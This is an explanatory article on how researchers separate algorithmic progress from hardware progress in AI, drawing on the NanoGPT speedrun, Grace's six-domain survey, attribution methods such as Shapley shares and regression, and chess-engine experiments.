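# Algorithmic progress compared with hardware progress in AI

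## What is algorithmic progress, and why did AI forecasters measure it?

Algorithmic progress is improvement in what a computer program achieves with a fixed amount of computation. It is one of two main reasons programs get better at tasks such as playing chess, planning timetables or producing text. The other is hardware progress, which means that newer machines deliver more computation per second or per dollar. Researchers have compared the two in several fields of computing, and people who wanted to forecast the development of artificial intelligence (AI) collected some of the data.

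The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows algorithmic progress on fixed hardware. Contestants train a small language model, a program that learns from text to predict the next word or part of a word. The record goes to the training program that most quickly brings the model's prediction error on a collection of web pages down to a set level. Every program runs on the same type of server, with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Training took 45 minutes in May 2024. By March 2026, 36 contributors had cut that to 1.43 minutes over 77 records, a 31-fold speedup, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems. The record later fell to 39.9 seconds, and in October 2026 *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported a time of 6.7 seconds.

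Few of these gains required a new idea. METR sorted the records by origin and found that techniques taken directly from existing papers and software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of earlier work for a factor of 3.0, and ideas that contestants invented for a factor of 1.6. Speedups multiply, so the three together make up the 31. One contestant gained 30% mainly by switching to a newly released library. Algorithmic progress therefore includes the spread of known techniques to programs that lacked them. The contest's pace is also a poor guide to the field's, because the early contestants were mostly catching up with published research.

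Even here, fixing the machine does not fix the amount of computation. A programmer can save time by having the chips perform fewer arithmetic operations, or by having them perform the same operations faster, for instance with less precise numbers. Only reducing the number of operations counts as progress per unit of computation. The analysis *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* used AI tools to estimate the operations behind each speedrun record. It found that the fall in operations closely tracks the fall in training time, and that faster execution plays a relatively minor part. Brunborg's record is harder to classify because the program uses more of the same machine. It relies on a large lookup table of which words tend to follow which phrases, and Brunborg built the table on the server's ordinary processors, which earlier programs had left mostly idle.

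### Compute, effective compute and doubling time

Compute is the amount of computation that a program uses, usually counted in arithmetic operations. It can grow because machines improve or because their owners buy more of them, and the term compute scaling covers both. Effective compute combines this growth with algorithmic progress:

effective compute = actual compute × the factor that better algorithms save

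If a laboratory triples its compute and its researchers halve the operations needed for a given result, its effective compute rises sixfold. It can then get results that would have taken six times its original compute with the old methods.

The doubling time of algorithmic progress is how long efficiency takes to double or, equivalently, how long the compute needed for a fixed result takes to halve. Training speed in the speedrun rose 31-fold in the first 22 months, which is almost five doublings, or one about every four and a half months. METR cites two analyses that found that the number of operations needed has fallen by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year since OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2 in 2019, which is a doubling time of 16 to 18 months. The speedrun's doubling time is shorter partly because the contest started with a slow program and partly because it measures savings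 in time rather than operations.

Most historical records are harder to interpret than the speedrun, because programs and machines changed together. Willison (2026) reports that training a model to the level of GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, when OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, and about $73 in January 2026, using eight H100s for three hours. This roughly 600-fold fall in seven years combines better training methods, better chips and a change in the hourly price of chips, and the total alone does not show how much each contributed.

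### Moore's law

The best-known description of hardware progress is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. People now use the name loosely for several related trends, including operations per second and operations per dollar. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) puts their usual doubling times between twelve months and three years. Over a decade, doubling every year multiplies a quantity by about a thousand, doubling every eighteen months by about a hundred, and doubling every three years by only ten. Yudkowsky notes that transistor density was still on trend in 2013, but the speed at which a single processor runs steps in sequence had fallen below its trend in 2004. Manufacturers turned to chips that carry out many steps at once, which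 helps only programs whose work can be divided that way.

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020) points out that hardware has improved so much, and so visibly, that improvements in algorithms are easy to overlook. Some early forecasts of AI relied almost entirely on hardware. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power of the human brain at roughly a hundred trillion operations per second, and used Moore's law to predict when a supercomputer would match it. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, several years ahead of his prediction, but human-level AI did not arrive with them. Yudkowsky argued that predicting hardware growth was not enough to predict when AI would arrive, because nobody knew how much hardware it would need.

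### The question behind the data

Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the long-term effects of advanced AI. In 2008 he had debated online with the economist Robin Hanson about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky tried to turn the dispute into a question about rates of return.

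The dispute is over the size of what Yudkowsky calls returns on cognitive reinvestment. Suppose an AI system does AI research, and the results make the next system a better researcher. If each improvement leads only to a smaller one, the process dies out. If the returns roughly sustain themselves, growth speeds up gradually, along with the rest of the economy. Much larger returns would produce Good's intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky expected the explosion, but he presented the size of the returns as an open problem and wanted researchers to test each position against historical growth curves.

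In Yudkowsky's example, human engineers thinking at a constant speed doubled the speed of computer chips about every eighteen months. If the engineers were themselves programs running on those chips, the first doubling would take eighteen months, the next nine, and the next four and a half, so computing speed would become infinite after thirty-six months. Yudkowsky did not believe this literal result, since physical limits would intervene. He concluded only that a trend produced by human researchers should speed up once the researchers do. A forecaster who extends the old curve implicitly assumes that the researchers will keep working at the same speed.

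The argument also applies to software, perhaps more strongly, because a program can rewrite code without waiting for a new chip factory. This was hypothetical in 2013, but by 2026 programs were doing some of this research. METR counted four speedrun records that credit an AI agent alongside a human. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 autonomous runs by 18 AI models on a version of the contest that focuses on the optimizer, the part of a training program that adjusts the model. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record.

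### Grace's survey of six domains

MIRI asked Katja Grace, then a visiting fellow, to find out how fast people had improved algorithms. MIRI wrote in *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released* that the work was meant to shed light on Yudkowsky's question. Grace (2013) explained in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that if algorithms reliably become twice as good in somewhere between half a year and five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long too. The steadiness of progress mattered as much as its speed, because large jumps would make it easier for a small group to get ahead of its competitors and stay there, while steady progress would make an abrupt transition less likely.

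Grace ran no old programs herself. She gathered records that already existed, most of them from competitions, rating lists and software developers.

| Domain | Tasks | Main records |
|---|---|---|
| SAT solving | Finding values that make a logical formula true, or showing that there are none | Competition results from 2007, 2009 and 2011; one researcher's collection of older solving times |
| Game playing | Chess and Go | Rating lists for chess programs; Go servers, tournaments and matches against people |
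| Factoring | Splitting large numbers into primes | Lists of the largest numbers factored |
| Physics simulation | Modelling physical systems, such as magnetic fusion | A 2004 report that made the case for large-scale simulation |
| Operations research | Linear and integer programming (finding the best plan under constraints); staff scheduling | Speed comparisons between versions of commercial programs; scheduling benchmarks |
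| Machine learning | Transcribing speech, parsing sentences, translating, recognising images | Government evaluations and research challenges |

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* describes itself as "a collection of first glances", and Grace called it a preliminary survey. The availability of data seems to have shaped the choice of domains. In the forum discussion of the report, one reader supposed that the problems were the ones with the easiest data to obtain, and others suggested additions, including the software that runs JavaScript in web browsers. On one benchmark, a 2012 version of Chrome ran 134 times as fast as the first release of Firefox, from 2002, on the same hardware. Grace warned that fields with well-kept records may improve faster than others.

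Grace's records also cover mostly the outputs of research, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to know its rate of return, which compares outputs with inputs. Grace found the inputs hard to measure. Even when one person writes a chess program, it is unclear how many hours the work took or how many of the ideas came from other programmers. She therefore assumed that effort stayed roughly stable over short spans of years and measured progress per calendar year. She cautioned that these rates might not carry over to a world with human-level AI, where researchers might be more productive and investment much larger.

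Grace generally measured algorithmic progress in a domain by taking the total improvement and subtracting an estimate of what faster hardware had contributed. She found that gains from algorithmic progress were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware progress, which means algorithms accounted for roughly a third to a half of the total improvement. If hardware contributes 100 units of improvement and algorithms contribute 50, algorithms account for 50 of the 150 units, or a third. If both contribute 100, algorithms account for half.

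This sum requires units that can be added, such as doublings of speed or points on a chess rating scale. For example, ten doublings from hardware and five from algorithms fit the lower end of the range, although the corresponding speedups, about 1,000-fold and 32-fold, look far more unequal.

Some of the six domains support the range more than others. Grace judged that hardware and algorithms contributed about equally in chess, Go and the physics simulations, though the chess estimates were very noisy. She could not tell how much of the progress in factoring was due to hardware, and her summary of machine learning describes trends in accuracy without dividing them between hardware and algorithms. Machine learning, the field closest to modern AI, therefore contributed little to the number that AI forecasters took from the report.

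Her other main finding was that improvements were mostly incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve on the scale of years. Progress varied a good deal from year to year, but almost every year brought some gain. As a next step, she proposed obtaining historical programs and running them on modern machines, which would separate the contributions of software and hardware more reliably than subtraction.

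### From the survey to AI timelines

The finding passed into forecasting through AI Impacts, a project Grace helped to found that collects evidence on the future of AI. AI Impacts lists its *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) under AI timelines, its heading for work on when advanced AI will arrive. Algorithmic progress affects these timelines because it makes effective compute grow faster. If hardware alone doubles the available computation every eighteen months, and algorithms add half as many doublings, effective compute doubles every twelve months. If algorithms add as many doublings as hardware does, it doubles every nine. A forecaster who counts only hardware would expect to wait 50 to 100% longer for a given level of effective compute than one who accepts Grace's range.

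AI Impacts restated Grace's result more generally. Grace had written about tasks in the areas she examined, whereas AI Impacts wrote on its page that algorithmic progress contributes 50 to 100% as much as hardware to "overall performance progress". It marked the estimate "low confidence" and added that it had not recently examined the topic carefully. The rest of the page is largely excerpts and figures from the 2013 report. AI Impacts warned that it had not updated these points for developments since 2013, and that machine learning in particular had seen more progress by 2017.

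## How can a gain be divided between algorithms and hardware?

Historical records usually contain old programs on old machines and new programs on new machines. To divide the gain between algorithms and hardware, a researcher has to measure or estimate what would have happened if only one of them had changed. The five main ways of doing this can give different answers even when every measurement is exact.

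### An invented example

Suppose a task gets harder as its size, n, grows. An old program uses algorithm A, which needs n² steps. A new program uses algorithm B, which needs 1,000n steps. In the time allowed, the old machine performs 10,000 steps and the new machine 100 million. The largest task that each combination can finish is:

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 100 | 10,000 |
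| Algorithm B | 10 | 100,000 |

B is ten times worse than A on the old machine and ten times better on the new one. They perform equally at size 1,000, where each needs a million steps. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) uses a similar pair of algorithms as an analogy for neural networks, some of which perform poorly at small scale but well at large scale.

In this invented history, people moved from A on the old machine to B on the new one. The size they could handle rose from 100 to 100,000, a thousandfold gain. The question is how much of that gain to credit to B.

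### Why researchers use logarithms

Because speedups multiply, researchers calculate shares from their logarithms, which add. If better hardware makes a program 100 times as fast and a better algorithm makes it another 10 times as fast, the total speedup is 1,000 times, or three powers of ten. Hardware contributes two of these and the algorithm one, so their shares are two thirds and one third. Counting in doublings gives the same shares.

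Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate a 3,360-fold saving in training compute for language models. Two changes provide a factor of 1,309, and all the others provide a factor of about 2.6. Because these factors multiply to give the total, their shares should be calculated on a log scale, where the two changes account for 88% of the gain and the others for 12%. Dividing each factor by the total would instead give 39% and less than 0.1%, leaving most of the gain unexplained.

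Some measures, such as the Elo rating in chess, need no conversion. Elo is a scale of playing strength on which the gap between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. Grace treats each doubling of a chess program's speed as adding a roughly constant number of Elo points, so a researcher can divide a gain in points directly between hardware and algorithms.

### The residual method

The residual method, which Grace used for chess and Go, subtracts the gain due to faster hardware from the total gain and attributes the rest to algorithms. It requires only performance records and a rough estimate of how much faster hardware improves performance, so it works even when nobody can run the old programs any more. It assumes that the same hardware would have helped the old and new programs equally.

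That assumption fails in the example. The new machine is 10,000 times as fast as the old one. With algorithm A, this makes the largest task 100 times bigger, which leaves a factor of ten, or a third of the gain on a log scale, for algorithms. With algorithm B, it makes the largest task 10,000 times bigger. That is more than the whole gain, so the residual implies that algorithms got ten times worse.

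Any error in the hardware estimate causes an equal and opposite error in the estimate for algorithms. A Swedish rating list moved its chess programs to better computers in 2008, and from that change Grace calculated that doubling the processor's speed had added between 0 and 30 Elo points. The figure she found in chess forums was 60 points per doubling.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares the method to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that measured inputs do not explain. The usual version for AI assumes that capability equals algorithmic quality times training compute, so it divides capability by compute to find algorithmic quality. The result therefore includes the effects of anything else that improved, such as the training data.

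### Successive versions on fixed hardware

Running every version of a program on the same machine removes hardware differences from the comparison. This method suits commercial software with dated releases. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reproduces such a comparison for two commercial solvers, programs that solve a class of mathematical problems, over 21 years.

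The measured gain depends on both the machine and the test problems. In the example, a tester would report B as a tenfold setback on the old machine but a tenfold advance on the new one. Grace noted that her fastest figures for integer programming came from modern problems on modern hardware, the setting newer versions were written for.

Time limits can also hide progress. In the solver comparison, the tester stopped each run after 30,000 seconds, about eight hours, and recorded any unfinished problem as taking exactly that long. Hernandez and Brown point out that this makes the early versions look faster than they were. In the example, a task of size 100,000 takes B 100 million steps, the most the new machine allows. A would need 10 billion, but the tester would stop it at 100 million and record a tie, missing a hundredfold improvement.

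### The time-leap experiment

A time-leap experiment runs old programs on new machines and new programs on old machines, which fills in the two cells of the table that have no historical data. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* describes a contest between a team of modern SAT solvers on a computer from 1999 and a team of solvers from around 2000 on a computer from 2019. Each solver has 900 seconds per problem, and the team that solves more problems wins. The two teams solved similar numbers of problems. In the invented example, the old program on the new machine would win easily, since it handles size 10,000 and the new program on the old machine handles only size 10.

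The method replaces an assumption about hardware with a measurement, but it takes a lot of work. The SAT researchers needed problems that were neither too easy for the new solvers nor too hard for the old machine. They rejected one early collection because a modern solver finished almost every problem in under a second, and recent competition problems because some were too large for the old computer. One well-known old solver would not run on any modern system they tried. They also left out solvers that use many processors at once, because the 1999 machine could not have run them properly, so the comparison does not measure progress on those solvers.

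Even a careful experiment cannot fully separate software progress from hardware progress, because programmers write code to exploit the features of new chips and chip designers respond to the needs of current programs. Some of what the experiment counts as software progress therefore exists only because of the hardware, and vice versa.

### Shapley shares

Once the old and new programs have both been run on the old and new machines, the total gain can be split by changing the algorithm first or the machine first. The gain attributed to the algorithm differs between the two orders. A Shapley share is a factor's average contribution over every possible order. Lloyd Shapley devised the method to divide a group's winnings among its members.

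Let v stand for performance. The two contributions are:

algorithms = ½ × [v(B, old) − v(A, old)] + ½ × [v(B, new) − v(A, new)]

hardware = ½ × [v(A, new) − v(A, old)] + ½ × [v(B, new) − v(B, old)]

They always add up to the total gain, v(B, new) − v(A, old), and dividing each by that total gives its share.

In powers of ten, the sizes in the table are 2 on the old machine and 4 on the new one for A, and 1 and 5 for B. Switching from A to B subtracts 1 on the old machine and adds 1 on the new one, so the average contribution of algorithms is zero. The new machine adds 2 for A and 4 for B, an average of 3, so on a log scale hardware accounts for the whole thousandfold gain.

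Yet B is clearly useful. For a task of size 100,000, it cuts the compute needed a hundredfold, from A's 10 billion steps to 100 million. The Shapley share is zero because B's loss on the old machine cancels its gain on the new one, but almost nobody with the new machine would care about that loss.

The scale matters as much as the averaging. On plain sizes instead of logarithms, B loses 90 on the old machine and gains 90,000 on the new one. The average is 44,955, or 45% of the total gain of 99,900. This differs from the logarithmic answer even though the programs and machines are the same, so the share due to algorithms is defined only after someone chooses a reference level and a scale.

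Under these formulas, the algorithm contribution minus the hardware contribution equals v(B, old) − v(A, new), which is the difference between the two SAT teams' scores. The team that wins the contest therefore represents the cause with the larger Shapley share, but calculating the shares also requires the other two cells, v(A, old) and v(B, new).

### Compute needed to reach a reference level

Another method counts the operations that each algorithm needs to reach the same performance. Hernandez and Brown counted the operations needed to train later networks to the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. These counts don't depend on chip speed, so the reduction in operations gives the factor by which better algorithms multiply effective compute.

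The choice of level can decide the answer:

| Size of task | Steps for A | Steps for B | Effect of switching to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 times more compute |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 1 million | no change |
| 100,000 | 10 billion | 100 million | 100 times less compute |
| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | 1 billion | 1,000 times less compute |

Erdil and Besiroglu make the same objection to the AlexNet measurement. An early method can reach an easy level of performance with a little more compute, which makes better algorithms look unimportant, but it may never reach a hard level, which makes better algorithms look like the whole explanation. The two calculate that the estimated pace of progress in image classification could differ about tenfold between easy and hard levels.

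The method also misses the progress that first made a level reachable, because there is no earlier program to measure from. Hernandez and Brown give the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at Go. They guess that simply enlarging an earlier game-playing system to match AlphaGo's strength could have taken at least a thousand times as much compute. They therefore think their own figures are too low.

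A researcher can instead fix the compute and measure how much performance rises. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress both ways. The two estimates can differ. For example, with the new machine's 100 million steps, B handles tasks ten times as large as A does, but A would need a hundred times the compute to match B, because the size of A's largest task grows only with the square root of the steps.

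Gundlach and colleagues replace the single number with a function, f(C). If the old algorithm uses compute C, the new one reaches the same performance with C / f(C). In the example, A solves a task of size √C in C steps and B needs 1,000√C steps for the same task, so f(C) = √C / 1,000. This is 0.1 at 10,000 steps, 1 at a million and 100 at 10 billion.

If people adopt B and then make no further changes, measured progress over A continues as C grows, because every hundredfold increase in C makes f(C) ten times larger. Gundlach and colleagues show that this can happen with language models. They compare one series of models, trained with increasing amounts of compute, to two older designs. Efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to one design. It doesn't grow relative to the other, because the new models beat that design by the same factor at every scale. Rapid progress relative to an old program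 is therefore not evidence that today's programs are still improving.

### Regression

When nobody can rerun the programs, a researcher can fit a statistical model to published results. Erdil and Besiroglu modeled the accuracy of image classifiers using their training compute, training data and year of publication. They treated improvement over the years, at equal compute and data, as algorithmic progress. The fitted model predicts results for combinations that nobody tested, such as a 2012 method trained with a later method's compute. They used these predictions to calculate Shapley shares for compute, data and algorithms, averaging over the six possible orders of the three causes.

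A regression uses results at many levels of performance, so the researcher does not have to pick one. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* describes this as averaging over the levels, and notes that it requires a lot of data and a formula for how performance scales, which is unlikely to be exactly right. Erdil and Besiroglu also assumed a constant rate of algorithmic progress, because they had too few early results to estimate anything more flexible.

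A simple formula can hide how the algorithm's effect depends on the machine. Suppose a researcher fits a regression to the logarithms of all four sizes in the example, adding one effect for the algorithm and one for the machine. The estimated effect of the algorithm is zero, which matches the Shapley share. But the regression also predicts that both algorithms handle size 32 on the old machine and 32,000 on the new one, and all four predictions are wrong. With only the two combinations that occurred in history, the regression could not separate the two effects.

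Estimates from real data can also be biased because, as Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after they have seen how good their algorithms are. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the most data, the regression attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If good algorithms let a laboratory use less data, the regression overestimates algorithmic progress.

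Whitfill simulated this with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The regression estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and hidden algorithmic quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of the error depends on how much quality varies between laboratories in the simulation, but its direction does not. More records of the same kind would not correct the error. Whitfill recommends running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or finding cases where a laboratory's compute changed for reasons unrelated to the quality of its algorithms.

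### Software adapted to bigger computers

Much of the difficulty in dividing a gain comes from treating all software progress as one thing. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed dividing progress in chess into better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers.

Christiano wanted to know how fast software would improve if research on it expanded enormously. He offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that could measure how much of the gain came from better software and how much came from adapting software to new hardware. The experiment has two matches, and each finds the least compute one program needs to beat the other. In the first, the new program plays against the old program running on hardware from its own time, which measures better software alone.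 In the second, the old program plays against the new program running on new hardware, which measures better software and adaptation together.

In the invented example, B needs ten times as much compute as A to match A's performance on the old machine, but A needs 100 times as much as B to match B's performance on the new one. B is therefore worse software by a factor of ten, but better adapted to large machines by a factor of 1,000 (10 × 100).

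Christiano added that the new side should use whatever modern program works best on a small computer, even if it is not the modern champion. Under that rule, a programmer who knows both algorithms can still choose A for the old machine, so B's arrival causes no loss there and still brings a tenfold gain on the new machine. This raises the Shapley share of algorithms on a log scale from zero to a sixth. Studies can thus differ in whether "new algorithms" means the latest program or the best program anyone knows.

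Improvements like B are scale-dependent, meaning they save more compute, or only help at all, in larger training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical improvement that halves the compute needed for a small training run and cuts it a thousandfold for a run ten billion times as large. Anyone who tested it only on the small run would think it was minor.

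Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show how the residual method goes wrong with such improvements. Let A now stand for the quality of algorithms and T for training compute, and suppose that capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T. Once A is larger than T, capability is T × T, and better algorithms add nothing until compute grows. A researcher who divides capability by compute in this case gets T, and so reports every increase in compute as an algorithmic advance.

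They also offer a less pessimistic explanation of the historical pattern. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have large computers. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for improvements that work at a fixed scale, but nobody has tested how many they would find.

### Better machines and bigger budgets

Counting only operations does not show whether a laboratory bought better machines or more of them. This distinction matters a great deal in machine learning, though it hardly matters when researchers compare one ordinary computer from 1999 with one from 2019.

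Hernandez and Brown estimated that the effective compute in the largest AI training runs rose 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018, a figure they called speculative. They multiplied an estimate of 300,000-fold growth in compute by the 25-fold efficiency gain from better algorithms that they had measured in image classification. They attributed a factor of eight of the 300,000-fold growth to Moore's law, at a doubling every two years, and the remaining factor of almost 40,000 to larger budgets and methods of using many chips at once.

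On a log scale, algorithms account for about 61% of the gain when compared with better chips alone, and about 20% when compared with all growth in compute, which includes higher spending. Both figures are correct, and a forecaster needs both because spending can rise much faster than chips improve, but only while there is money to fund the increase.

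## How much of the improvement in chess engines came from better programs?

Christiano chose chess for the experiment he proposed in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* because it has a long record of computer play and a clear measure of strength. Several people have compared old and new chess programs directly, and their estimates of how much of the improvement came from better programs range from about a third to about three quarters. Much of this disagreement arises because they compared the programs at different levels of play.

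### How an engine chooses a move

A chess program, or engine, looks ahead from the current position and judges the positions it could reach. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* describes the evaluation function, which turns a position into a number, usually in hundredths of a pawn. A knight or bishop is worth 300 to 350, a rook about 500 and a queen 850 to 1,000. The engine adjusts the total for factors such as king safety and how freely the pieces can move.

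The search supplies the positions to evaluate. The engine lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on, forming a tree. It evaluates the positions at the ends of the branches and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. With 35 legal moves in each position, looking four levels ahead (two moves by each side) requires evaluating 1.5 million positions, and looking eight levels ahead requires evaluating more than two trillion.

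Engines therefore prune the tree. Suppose an engine has found a move that leaves it three pawns ahead. It then examines a second move and finds a reply that limits the engine's lead to two pawns. It can drop the second move without checking the opponent's other replies, because they could only make that move worse. This method, alpha-beta search, gives the same answer as a full search to the same depth. At best, it reduces the number of positions examined to the square root of the number in a full search, so that eight levels take 1.5 million positions instead of two trillion. In practice, each further level multiplies the work by about six.

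Later methods reduce the search further but risk missing good moves. An engine can search moves less deeply if they looked poor in an earlier round. It can also test what happens if it skips its turn, and abandon the line if it is still far ahead. Regan writes that programmers attribute much of the gain from software to these two ideas. The first can bring the multiplier for each further level below two. Ten levels then take about a thousand positions, compared with 60 million at a multiplier of six, although the engine looks at many lines less thoroughly.

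Pruning also lets a program gain more depth from a faster machine. If each level multiplies the work by six, a machine has to be six times as fast to look one level further ahead, but only twice as fast if pruning cuts the multiplier to two. Part of the apparent gain from hardware therefore depends on the program.

### Elo ratings and Grace's estimate

Regan gives the formula behind the Elo scale. A player rated x points above an opponent can expect this share of the points, counting a draw as half:

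expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400))

| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

A given gap in Elo rating corresponds to the same expected score anywhere on the scale, but very large gaps are hard to measure because the weaker player almost never scores a point.

Grace found that chess programs had improved by about 50 Elo a year over four decades, and judged, on very noisy evidence, that hardware and algorithms had contributed about equally. One of her main sources was the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list, where the top program's rating rose by about 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007, then jumped in 2008. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the association plays programs against one another on standard hardware. But it moves to faster machines from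 time to time, so its ratings reflect both better programs and faster hardware.

To separate the effect of better programs from that of faster computers, Grace used the association's change of computers in 2008. The change raised the average rating by 120 points, but the new computers also had four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, so she had to subtract estimates of the effects of both. From what remained, she estimated that a doubling of speed adds 0 to 30 points.

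If processor speed doubles every eighteen months, a gain of 30 points per doubling means that faster hardware would add 20 points a year, or 40% of the annual gain. At the 60 points per doubling that Grace found in chess forums, it would add 40 points a year, or 80%. An estimate of about half is within this range, but the evidence hardly favours it over other shares in the range.

Grace found it implausible that better software contributed nothing to the rise in ratings between 1978 and 1989, though the chess writers David Levy and Monty Newborn had matched the whole rise to deeper search on faster machines. Software was clearly adding points in her own time. On equal hardware, the best engine on a 2013 list was rated 256 points above the best engine of 2006.

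### What a faster machine adds

Ken Thompson, who developed the chess machine BELLE, tested the value of deeper search in the late 1970s. He had BELLE play twenty-game matches against versions of itself that looked further ahead, so depth was the only difference between the players. Between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, each extra level of search added about 200 Elo. Levy and Newborn estimated that searching one more level required a sixfold increase in speed. By that estimate, doubling the speed would add about 77 points. Above 2,000 Elo, roughly the strength of the best programs in 1980, each further level added less.

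Builders of chess machines disagreed about how quickly the gains from deeper search would shrink. In 1990 Hans Berliner and colleagues concluded from games between versions of the same program that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Feng-hsiung Hsu and colleagues, who had built the machine Deep Thought, predicted that a machine searching 14 or 15 levels deep would reach a rating of 3,400. Regan places the outcome between the two forecasts. Deep Thought's successor, IBM's Deep Blue, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but played far below a 3,400 rating.

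Matches between versions of one program tend to exaggerate the gains. In *SSDF figures suggest 35 Elo per doubling of speed*, Nerici (2003) suggested this as one reason why Thompson's gains were larger than those on the Swedish list. In a later comparison, Stockfish 13 was 631 points stronger than Stockfish 3 in the Stockfish team's own tests, but 379 points stronger on a rating list where both had played many other engines.

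The most detailed measurements come from Hippke, who took up Christiano's call for experiments. For *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021), he played Stockfish 8 against itself with half the thinking time, then halved the time again, twelve times in all. He started from a speed at which a public list rated the engine at 3,302. The table groups his results by four halvings at a time:

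| Positions searched per move | Rating | Average loss per halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million down to 1.1 million | 3,302 to 3,205 | 24 |
| 1.1 million down to 68,000 | 3,205 to 2,802 | 101 |
| 68,000 down to 4,300 | 2,802 to 1,903 | 225 |

The first halving of compute lowered the engine's rating by 14 points and the last by 335. In a comment on Christiano's post, Hippke summarized this as a gain of about 300 points per doubling at very low compute, falling to about 30 after some ten doublings. The figures are uneven from one halving to the next, and they may all be too large because the engine played only itself. The gain per doubling also differs between engines. For Houdini 3, an engine from 2013, it stayed above 70 points up to about four million positions a move, while for Stockfish 8 it was already below 70 at about one million.

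Part of the decline comes from the rating scale. Regan points out that a strong engine can probably draw some share of its games against any opponent, however good. If it draws 10% and loses the rest, it scores 5%, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 510 points. Their games alone could not produce a larger gap, however good the opponent. As engines approach perfect play, neither faster machines nor better programs can add many points.

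### Crafty in 1995 and 2010

In 2010, members of the forum TalkChess argued over whether hardware or software had contributed more to computer chess. Robert Hyatt, the author of the engine Crafty, tested his own program and published the results in *Final results*, under the name bob. He ran a version from 1995 and the latest version on the same machine, against the same opponents and from the same starting positions, for about 30,000 games each. The latest version's rating was 360 points higher.

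To measure the effect of hardware, Hyatt gave the 1995 version half its normal time and then a quarter. It lost about 76 points at the first halving and 88 at the second, so he assumed an average of 80 per doubling. The same version searched 20,000 positions a second on a Pentium PC in 1995 and could search 30 million on a six-core PC in 2010. The speedup was about a thousandfold, or ten doublings, after allowing for the inefficiency of splitting a search between cores. Ten doublings at 80 points each add 800 points, so Hyatt credited hardware with two thirds of the gain and software with one third.

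The 360-point figure was measured, but the 800-point figure extrapolates to ten doublings of speed from a trend seen over two halvings. Hyatt's own data suggest that the loss grows as the program slows down, which would make 800 too low. But subtracting 800 points from the old version's rating of about 2,490 gives about 1,690, and another member asked how such a weak program could have beaten grandmasters in 1995. Hyatt answered that it had done so only in fast games. He added that he did not particularly trust either total but expected their ratio to hold.

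In *Crafty tests show that Software has advanced more*, another programmer, Don, had already drawn the opposite conclusion from Hyatt's preliminary results. Crafty was no longer among the best engines. Rybka 4, the leader in 2010, was about 300 points stronger, so Don added 300 to Crafty's preliminary gain of 377. At 60 points per doubling of speed, the total of 677 points was equivalent to 11.3 doublings, or a machine about 2,500 times as fast. At that stage, Hyatt estimated that hardware had become only 1,500 times as fast.

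These two changes account for the whole disagreement. Adding 300 points for Rybka while keeping Hyatt's 800 for hardware raises the software share from 31% to about 45%. Also lowering the value of each doubling in hardware speed from 80 points to 60 raises the share to just over half. Hyatt was not ready to accept the 300 points, because Crafty might have had a serious flaw. But he had said that Crafty was competitive with any program in the mid-1990s, so a comparison of the best programs of each period has to include how far it later fell behind.

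The two also disagreed about which machines to compare. Don objected that using the Pentium as the 1995 baseline made the hardware gain look too large, because faster computers existed then. Hyatt replied that almost everyone in computer chess used Intel PCs in both periods. If the fastest machines counted, he wrote, a 1995 Cray supercomputer would beat any single-chip PC of 2010, and the comparison would show no hardware progress.

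A later study, Tom Adamczewski's *The relative importance of hardware and software progress* (2022), had a similar result to Hyatt's. Erdil and Besiroglu report that it examined the improvement in engines at a fixed clock speed and found hardware roughly twice as important as software.

### Stockfish at the speed of old computers

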